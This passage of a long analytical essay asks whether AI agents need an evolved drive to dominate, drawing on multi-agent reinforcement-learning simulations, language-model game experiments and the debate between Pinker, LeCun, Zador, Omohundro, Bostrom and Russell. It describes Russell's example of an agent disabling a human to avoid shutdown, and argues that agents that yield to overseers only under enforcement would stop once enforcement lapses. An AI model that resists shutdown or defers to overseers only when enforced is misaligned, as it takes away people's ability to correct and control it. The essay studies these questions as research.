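More capable agents also tend to get more food and have more offspring. A child's score is close to that of its stronger parent, sometimes with a random mutation added. Mao and Tino varied how different the original agents were and how large the mutations could be, and ran each combination 20 times for 30,000 steps. They measured hierarchy from the network of who had accepted whom as speaker. Their hierarchy score is 0 when influence runs neatly from level to level, and close to 1 when it has no clear direction.

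When the typical mutation was 0.1 points or less, the score stayed above 0.9 however different the original agents were. With typical mutations of 1 or 2 points, it was consistently low, which means a clear hierarchy. Small mutations leave agents with nearly equal abilities, because inheritance keeps pulling children towards the strongest line. The speaker rule suggests that hardly any hierarchy can build up among such agents. If β is 1, for illustration, three agents with abilities of 100, 101 and 102 become speaker 9%, 24% and 67% of the time. If their abilities are 100, 100.1 and 100.2, the chances are 30%, 33% and 37%.

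The model therefore shows how inherited differences can sustain a hierarchy of influence when mutation keeps renewing them. It doesn't address whether agents can learn a ranking, and it includes no fighting or backing down. Mao and Tino leave the study of abilities that change with experience to later work.

### Imitation, wording and payoffs

Aggression among language-model agents has at least three possible explanations. The model may be continuing the kind of story that the situation resembles, reacting to particular words in the prompt, or choosing the actions with the highest payoffs. These explanations can overlap. For example, the word "attack" may influence the model because of the stories in which it usually appears.

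The best evidence on the effect of wording comes from older models. In *Strategic Behavior of Large Language Models* (2023), Lorè and Heydari gave three models the same games under different descriptions. In *Same Game, Different Story* (2026), Mousavi Davoudi, Gharagozlou and colleagues reconstructed some of the results from the published charts, at 300 runs per cell. The table shows how often GPT-4 cooperated when the prompt described a meeting of chief executives and when it described a conversation between friends.

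| Game | Business meeting | Friends |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's Dilemma | 0% | 99% |
| Chicken | 0% | 99% |
| Stag Hunt (cooperation pays if the other cooperates too) | 82% | 100% |
| Harmony (cooperation always pays) | 100% | 100% |

In the business version, GPT-4 responded to the payoffs to some extent, cooperating when that earned more. In the friends version, it cooperated almost regardless of the payoffs. In Chicken, two copies of GPT-4 would not form a dominance relationship under either description without some memory of past rounds, because they would clash every time in the business version and nearly always both yield in the friends version. Llama 2's cooperation rate in Chicken rose similarly, from 14% in the business version to 93% in the friends version, while GPT-3.5's rose from 13% to 34%.

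Smaller cues in the prompt can matter too. In *The Hunger Game Debate* (2025), four newer models hardly behaved competitively in debates until the prompt announced a competition, and then they became boastful, inflammatory and aggressive. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) found that two agents' strategies depended on which one the prompt named first, and suggests that the model treats that agent as having higher status. An experimenter who always lists agent 1 first could therefore create a ranking by accident. Masumori and Ikegami found that replacing "attack and kill" with "attack and eliminate" or just "attack" made little difference, but all three versions describe violence.

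Chupilkin's results are the strongest sign that payoffs matter. Every game lasted at most ten rounds, but only some agents knew this. When they did, all 80 games ended in an attack, compared with 65% when the length was unknown. The Sonnet model never attacked when the length was unknown, but attacked in every game when it was known. Game theory predicts this, because an agent that expects an attack in the last round has less reason to hold back in the one before, and so on back to the start. Some agents gave this argument in their written reasoning.

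The agents may also have been repeating a textbook result. Barrie and Törnberg (2025), in *Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage*, examined a study in which language-model agents had seemed to develop shared conventions spontaneously. They showed the study's prompt to 14 models and asked whether it resembled any known theory. Most models identified a coordination game and the best move, and many correctly predicted how the whole group would behave. Chicken is at least as famous, so agents that split into hawks and doves might be reproducing a known result. However, a model that recognises a game may not play the standard solution. GPT-4 played the same Chicken payoffs in opposite ways under two descriptions, so it was not simply recalling one standard answer.

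Models also pick up human habits about rank. In *Do LLM Agents Mirror Socio-Cognitive Effects in Power-Asymmetric Conversations?* (2026), high-status agents were more persuasive and low-status agents complied more often with harmful requests. Tuning the models on human preferences did not significantly change these effects, which suggests the effects come mostly from the original training text.

An experiment that varies the wording and the payoffs separately could distinguish between the explanations. Agents would play Chicken Coop's game under a story about fighting for food and under a neutral description with two options called A and B, with the labels and the order of the agents shuffled. Each version would also run with the loss from a clash cut from 10 points to 1, so that yielding is no longer the better choice. If payoffs drive the behaviour, agents should escalate more when the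 loss is smaller, under both descriptions. If wording drives it, the story should affect escalation more than the size of the loss does. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) uses half of this design for a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, keeping the payoffs fixed and varying the agents' personas, instructions and memory format, with 30 simulations per condition.

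Neutral wording would not fully prevent imitation, because a model can recognise Chicken from its payoffs. Barrie and Törnberg doubt that disguising a known game is enough, and suggest inventing one that the model cannot have seen. A useful version would resemble Chicken but change the payoffs so that the standard answer loses points.

Winner and loser effects would be easier to test in these agents than in animals, because an agent's past is only text. Experimenters could give copies of the same model invented records of wins or losses, pair each copy with a new opponent, and compare how often it escalated with how often copies without a record did. The records should list only choices and points, because words such as "won" and "defeated" could evoke human stories about confident winners.

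## Does dominance need a drive for dominance?

Several scientists have argued that AI systems will not seek to dominate anyone, because animals seek dominance due to an evolved drive and AI systems did not evolve. The psychologist Steven Pinker made this argument in 2015 and 2018, and the computer scientist Yann LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador made it in 2019. The argument does not depend on how capable the technology is, so it also applies to the AI agents built since then. Simulations of learning agents rewarded only for resources test one part of it, whether dominance can arise without a drive for dominance.

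### The argument from evolved drives

In *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, Pinker (2015) defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and argues that the goals come from somewhere else. "Being smart is not the same as wanting something," he writes. He attributes human despots to natural selection, which shaped circuits in the primate brain that respond to testosterone. He thinks people who fear a robot takeover are projecting the psychology of an alpha male onto machines.

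In *We're told to fear robots* (Popular Science, 2018), adapted from his book *Enlightenment Now*, Steven Pinker argues that human reasoning comes bundled with goals such as dominating rivals and amassing resources because it is a product of natural selection, which is competitive. A designed system, he writes, could just as easily think like the shmoos, comic-strip creatures that use their ingenuity to barbecue themselves for people to eat.

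In Scientific American's *Don't Fear the Terminator*, LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Facebook, and Zador, of Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, compare intelligence to horns, which can help an animal dominate others but do not make it want to. They argue that the impulse to dominate grew out of the survival instinct that animals evolved, and that machines never needed to evolve one, so people can give them intelligence without that instinct.

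LeCun and Zador also compare species and conclude that seeking dominance goes with testosterone more than with intelligence. Female Asian elephants are highly intelligent and live in close groups without clear hierarchies, while the males often fight for dominance because only the strongest mate. Female orangutans do not seek dominance, but males sometimes fight over females.

The argument has four steps:

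1. Intelligence finds means to goals but does not supply the goals.
2. In animals, natural selection supplied the goal of dominating others.
3. AI systems have not gone through natural selection, so they lack this goal unless somebody builds it in.
4. A system that lacks the goal of dominating others will not try to dominate them.

Many people who worry about AI accept that intelligence does not supply goals. In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) calls a version of this the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, including counting grains of sand.

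It is less certain that AI systems escape selection. *The Selfish Machine* describes an argument by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, that competition between companies and between militaries already acts on AI systems as natural selection does, and will favour selfish ones. If he is right, LeCun and Zador's account of where dominance comes from implies that AI systems will develop it. But developers can also select for obedience, as breeders did with dogs, so the outcome depends on which systems they keep and copy.

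Learning agents bear most directly on the last step, which assumes that only something that values dominance for its own sake will dominate others.

### Dominating others as a means

The AI researcher Steve Omohundro had already argued against this assumption. His example in Omohundro (2013), *Rational agents have universal drives*, is a robot whose only goal is to win chess games. More computing power and money would help it win, so it has a reason to acquire both. If others hold the resources, he expects such a system to get them by "trade, manipulation, theft, domination, or murder", whichever works.

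Omohundro calls these tendencies drives, meaning subgoals that a system will act on unless something contradicts them, rather than evolved drives. Bostrom thinks the word is misleading because it suggests an urge one has to resist. He points out that most people have a reason to file their tax returns, but we wouldn't say they have a drive to do it.

Bostrom's version is the instrumental convergence thesis: some intermediate goals, such as acquiring resources, help with almost any final goal, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He adds qualifications that Omohundro's short list leaves out. Seeking more resources may not be worthwhile for an agent that lacks the technology to get them easily, or that competes with agents of similar power.

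In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow used decision theory to check the thesis for an agent with randomly chosen desires. The agent tended to preserve its desires and to prefer choices that left less to chance. But Gallow concluded that we should not think the agent more likely than not to choose to acquire resources. One objection is that resources matter mostly for what an agent can do with them later, so the model has to include actions whose benefits come from later use.

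In an online exchange reproduced as *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell answers LeCun with a simple example. An agent is rewarded only for fetching coffee. A human might switch it off before it gets the coffee, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. Russell argues that the agent's best policy is to press the button, however small the risk of being switched off, even though nobody gave it a survival instinct or a desire for power.

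LeCun answered that nobody would be foolish enough to build such a machine without safeguards in its objective. Zador answered that attacking humans is risky because they retaliate. In Russell's example, suppose the coffee is worth 1, the discount factor is 0.99, and the human would switch the agent off with probability p. Ignoring the discount for the walk to the coffee, not pressing is worth 1 − p. If pressing takes one step and leads to retaliation that stops the agent with probability s, it is worth 0.99 × (1 − s).

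| Situation | Pressing the button is better when p is |
|---|---|
| Pressing takes no time and carries no risk | above 0 |
| Pressing takes one step | above 1% |
| Pressing takes one step and carries a 5% risk of retaliation | above about 6% |
| Pressing also brings a penalty as large as the reward for the coffee | never |

Russell is right about the problem he defined, and Zador is right that small penalties change the answer. The remaining disagreement is whether designers will include the right penalties. Russell argued that they often won't, citing Facebook, which once maximised clicks and later had to stop. LeCun took the same case as evidence that people can correct an objective.

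Gathering is close to a working version of Russell's example, with the beam in place of the button and apples in place of the coffee. Agents got no reward for removing rivals, but they learned to do it where apples were scarce, though not where apples were very abundant. This supports both Russell's claim that aggression needs no built-in motive and Zador's claim that aggression is often not the best solution.

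LeCun also argued that a robot would have no reason to protect itself once it had delivered the coffee. That is true of a task that ends, but apples in the Gathering simulation grow back, so an agent has a recurring reason to remove a rival.

LeCun also argued that instrumental subgoals drive behaviour much more weakly than hardwired objectives do, and asked why, otherwise, orangutans don't dominate one another. A reinforcement-learning agent estimates the value of an attack that brings a later reward on the same scale as the value of eating an apple now. Delay and uncertainty lower the estimate for the attack. A reward 25 steps away keeps 78% of its value if the discount factor γ is 0.99 but only 7% if γ is 0.9, and Leibo and colleagues found less aggression in agents with lower discount factors. LeCun is therefore partly right, but how much weaker instrumental subgoals are depends on how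 far ahead an agent looks.

Orangutans are weak evidence for his view. Solitary animals rarely meet a rival when there is something worth fighting over, so an instrumental account would also predict little dominance among them. Male orangutans do fight over females, as both accounts predict.

### Rewarded moves, habits and plans

Instrumental aggression can mean three things, and the simulations are evidence for only two of them.

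Chicken Coop rewards escalation directly. Each episode lasts only one round, so a successful attack wins the prize immediately and aggression cannot serve a later goal.

In Gathering, aggression is a habit reinforced by later reward, because the apples come only after the shot. Leibo and colleagues interpret their model as covering only behaviour that arises from habit, not from conscious deliberation, because deep Q-networks belong to a class of algorithms that researchers consider a leading theory of habit learning in animals.

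Unlike a habitual attack, a planned attack depends on the agent's prediction of what it will lead to. If the agent learns that attacking no longer has that result, it can stop at once, without first losing reward. It can also attack in a situation it has never met, if it can work out that attacking would help, whereas a habit of attacking forms only after the agent happens to make an attack that brings reward.

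| Simulation | Where the reward comes from | Kind of aggression |
|---|---|---|
| Chicken Coop | Escalating against an opponent that yields, in the same round | Rewarded move |
| Gathering | Apples collected after the rival has gone | Habit |
| Perolat and colleagues' commons game | Apples collected after the rival has gone | Habit |
| Leimar and Bshary's contests | Attacking, through an inherited reward | Built-in motive |
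| DomWorld | No reward | Fixed rule |
| Language-model agents | No learning from reward during the run | Plan, imitation or a mixture |

The small trained agents don't plan their aggression. Their networks score the available actions but have no model of the world to predict what an attack would lead to. Language-model agents may be able to plan an attack, but existing experiments can't distinguish planning from imitation of human writing.

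This limits how far the results support Bostrom and Omohundro, whose arguments concern agents that recognise which means would help them. Bostrom expects more intelligent agents to be more likely to recognise such means. Gathering shows that trial and error can find the same means without any recognition, but an agent capable of reasoning might not choose them, because it could foresee retaliation or find a better alternative.

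### What the simulations refute

Dominance behaviour does not require an evolved drive. One clear counterexample is enough to show this, and in Rachum and colleagues' study, 300 groups of agents formed hierarchies without any intrinsic reward.

LeCun and Zador made a slightly different claim, about a drive to dominate, and nothing in Chicken Coop shows that the agents have one. But they went on to conclude that machines are unlikely to end up dominating us. That conclusion is about behaviour, and it does not follow from the absence of a drive. Pinker has the same problem, because he defines intelligence as the ability to find new means to a goal, and dominating others is one means an intelligent agent might find.

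A narrower version of their argument may still be true, namely that a lasting motive to dominate, one that persists when dominance no longer brings anything else, comes only from evolution or a designer. The agents in Chicken Coop give no reason to doubt this. With the same algorithm and payoffs, the top agent learned to escalate against everyone and the bottom agent learned to yield to everyone. If training had instilled a general desire for rank, the bottom agent should have it too, but it shows no sign of it.

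The results also don't show that hens or people lack a drive for dominance. An animal may have inherited a liking for winning even if it could have learned to fight without one. *Once AI systems become more intelligent than humans*, a discussion of a later post by LeCun, includes the reply that even among animals, dominant behaviour is often a way to get food or mates. That is a plausible explanation of why dominance evolved, but it doesn't establish what the animal finds rewarding. In Leimar and Bshary's model, rank matters because it brings offspring, but each individual experiences the attack as rewarding.

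### How a means could become a motive

A learned habit can look like a motive for a while. In Gathering, an agent's network may learn to assign a high value to any situation in which the rival is gone, although the agent never gets a reward for the rival's absence. If apples stopped bringing reward, further training would lower that value, but it would not lower an evolved reward for attacking.

An agent might also adopt a motive deliberately. Omohundro (2009, *AGI-08 Talk*) credits Carl Shulman with the idea that an agent in a conflict could add to its own goals a desire to retaliate even at a loss to itself, then show the other side that it had done so. The threat would deter others because the agent would now want to carry it out.

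The payoffs of Chicken Coop show how this could work. A subordinate yields because it would score 8 points less by fighting back. If it placed an extra value of more than 8 points on a clash, it would prefer to fight. An opponent that knew this would do better to yield, and the agent would collect 5 points per meeting without fighting. Its taste for fighting would have begun as a means to get the prize. McNamara and colleagues found that selection can produce a similar bias without any deliberate choice, when it favours individuals that overvalue a contested resource.

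In a gentler example from Bostrom, someone who decides to have a child may not value that child yet but may expect to come to love it for its own sake. Bostrom also thinks an agent could make honouring its past commitments a final goal so that others would trust it.

None of the small trained agents can do anything like this, because they cannot change the rewards that the experimenters set. These simulations therefore cannot test whether a more capable agent would turn dominance from a means into a goal.

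### Objections to drawing wider conclusions

One can object that the designers wrote the conflict into the payoffs. This is true of Chicken Coop, whose designers chose a game with two unequal stable outcomes. The objection is weaker for Gathering, where the designers made apples scarce and gave agents a beam but no reward for using it, and for the commons game, where the agents created the scarcity by harvesting too much.

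Payoffs with this structure also don't need fine tuning. Suppose two players in the same position each choose between two actions, and the game's four payoffs are put in random order. In one case out of four, the best reply to each action is the other action, so the game has two stable outcomes, each with one player getting more than the other. Real situations are not random draws, and in many of these games the better-paid action would not be aggressive. The calculation shows only that such games are common enough for the result to matter, not how often AI agents will meet them.

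The groups are also small and closed. Six agents meet only one another, and each meets every opponent about a hundred times between updates. In a group of 100 with the same training schedule, an agent would meet each opponent about five times between updates and would have to learn to treat 99 opponents differently. Stable relationships between individuals may well not form under these conditions. Human hierarchies get around the problem with visible signs of rank. Rachum and colleagues mention official titles, insignia and organisational charts, and note that a chain of command works in groups too large for any one person to know everyone. An experimenter could give each agent a visible badge and check whether other agents learn to yield to it.

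The agents' inability to skip meetings matters more. A subordinate in Chicken Coop gets −2 whenever its superior escalates. If it could skip the meeting and get 0, it would, and the hierarchy would collapse because the dominant agent would have nobody to take 5 points from. With other payoffs, the subordinate would stay. In the version of Chicken that Leibo and colleagues use as a standard example, an agent that yields to an aggressor gets 1, which is better than leaving for 0, so subordinates can accept a ranking even when they are free to leave.

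Two agents that could make binding agreements might reach a fairer arrangement by taking turns, earning an average of 1.5 each per meeting. The subordinate would gain, but a dominant agent that already gets 5 would refuse unless the subordinate could threaten it. Bargaining is therefore more likely to prevent a ranking if it happens early, before either agent has an advantage to protect.

Outranking other agents is also very different from controlling people. The agents in Chicken Coop all have the same powers, and the highest-ranked one can do nothing to the others except make them lose points. A machine would need real power over people to dominate them, and Pinker argues that without human cooperation even a very intelligent machine would be like a brain in a vat. Rankings among simulated agents are no evidence against that argument, which is about what machines can do. They are relevant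 only to the claim that machines would have no reason to try to dominate people.

The same mechanism could in principle keep agents subordinate to people, since an agent that reliably loses reward when it resists its overseers will learn to yield to them. In Chicken Coop, however, yielding is the better choice for a subordinate only while the superior escalates in at least 5/13 of their meetings. An agent that has learned to yield for this reason has a reason to stop once enforcement becomes rare.

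A hierarchy can reduce fighting, which Rachum and colleagues see as its main attraction. Once two agents have settled which of them ranks higher, they avoid the damaging clashes that undecided pairs keep having. Rachum and colleagues hope that groups of artificial agents could use rankings to coordinate, and they cite a study in which researchers built a dominance-like relationship into pairs of learning agents and both agents cooperated more. This is a good reason not to treat every ranking among agents as a danger. But a hierarchy mainly benefits the agents near the top, and it can be stable and peaceful without serving the interests of anyone outside the group.

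### Tests that separate means from motive

Making the prize worthless, which would distinguish agents that learned from resources from individuals with an inherited reward for attacking, can also tell habits from plans. Psychologists run a similar test on rats. They make a food less attractive, for instance by letting the rat eat its fill, and see whether it still presses the lever that used to deliver the food. The different kinds of aggression should respond differently:

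| Why the agent attacks | Just after the prize loses its value | After more training |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarded move or habit | keeps attacking | stops |
| Plan, if the agent knows about the change | stops | still does not attack |
| Built-in reward for attacking | keeps attacking | keeps attacking unless the costs are too high |

If the experimenter in Chicken Coop cuts the reward for escalating against a yielding opponent from 5 points to 0 and keeps the other payoffs the same, the advantage of escalating becomes −8q, where q is how often the opponent escalates. A dominant agent's opponents mostly yield, so q is close to zero and the agent has almost no reason to change. If the subordinate still escalates by accident 1% of the time, a dominant agent using the simple learning rule with a step size of 0.01 would need about 1,250 steps to stop escalating. An experimenter who ended the test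 sooner might mistake an old habit for a preference for fighting. If the agent instead lost 1 point for escalating against a yielding opponent, it would stop after about 94 steps.

Another test would move trained agents to a world in which yielding scores better than escalating. For example, an experimenter could put the top agent from a Chicken Coop group among five programmed opponents that always escalate. Yielding would then be better by 8 points per meeting, and under the simple rule the agent would yield to all of them within 13 steps. A real network that has almost stopped trying to yield would take longer, so the experimenter would have to make it try both actions now and then. If it still kept escalating, something other than the points would be driving it.

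Rachum and colleagues moved trained agents into groups of newcomers, but this does not answer the question because the payoffs stayed the same, so the old behaviour was still rewarded. Leibo and colleagues came closer. To work out the payoffs in Gathering, they ran matches that put aggressive policies from maps with few apples onto maps with plenty, but they reported the scores, not how often the transplanted agents fired. Counting the shots would show whether the agents stayed aggressive where aggression was useless, or fired less because they could see more apples.

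A third approach is to look for agents that give up reward for rank itself. In Chicken Coop a higher rank always brings more reward, so an agent that wants points and one that wants rank would behave alike. Rachum and colleagues suggest that future work add a penalty for being dominant. If every escalation carried a 6-point penalty, an agent would lose a net 1 point each time it escalated against an opponent that yields, and one that cared only about points should learn to stop. An agent that continued would give up at least 1 point per meeting for something other than points.

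That something else need not be rank. An agent that overvalues the prize, like the animals in McNamara and colleagues' simulations, would also give up 6 points for a prize worth 5. To tell the two apart, the experimenter could let the agent choose before each meeting whether to contest the prize or receive it without a contest. An agent that only overvalues the prize would take it without a contest. An agent that still preferred the contest, even when it lost more points that way, would value attacking or winning in itself.
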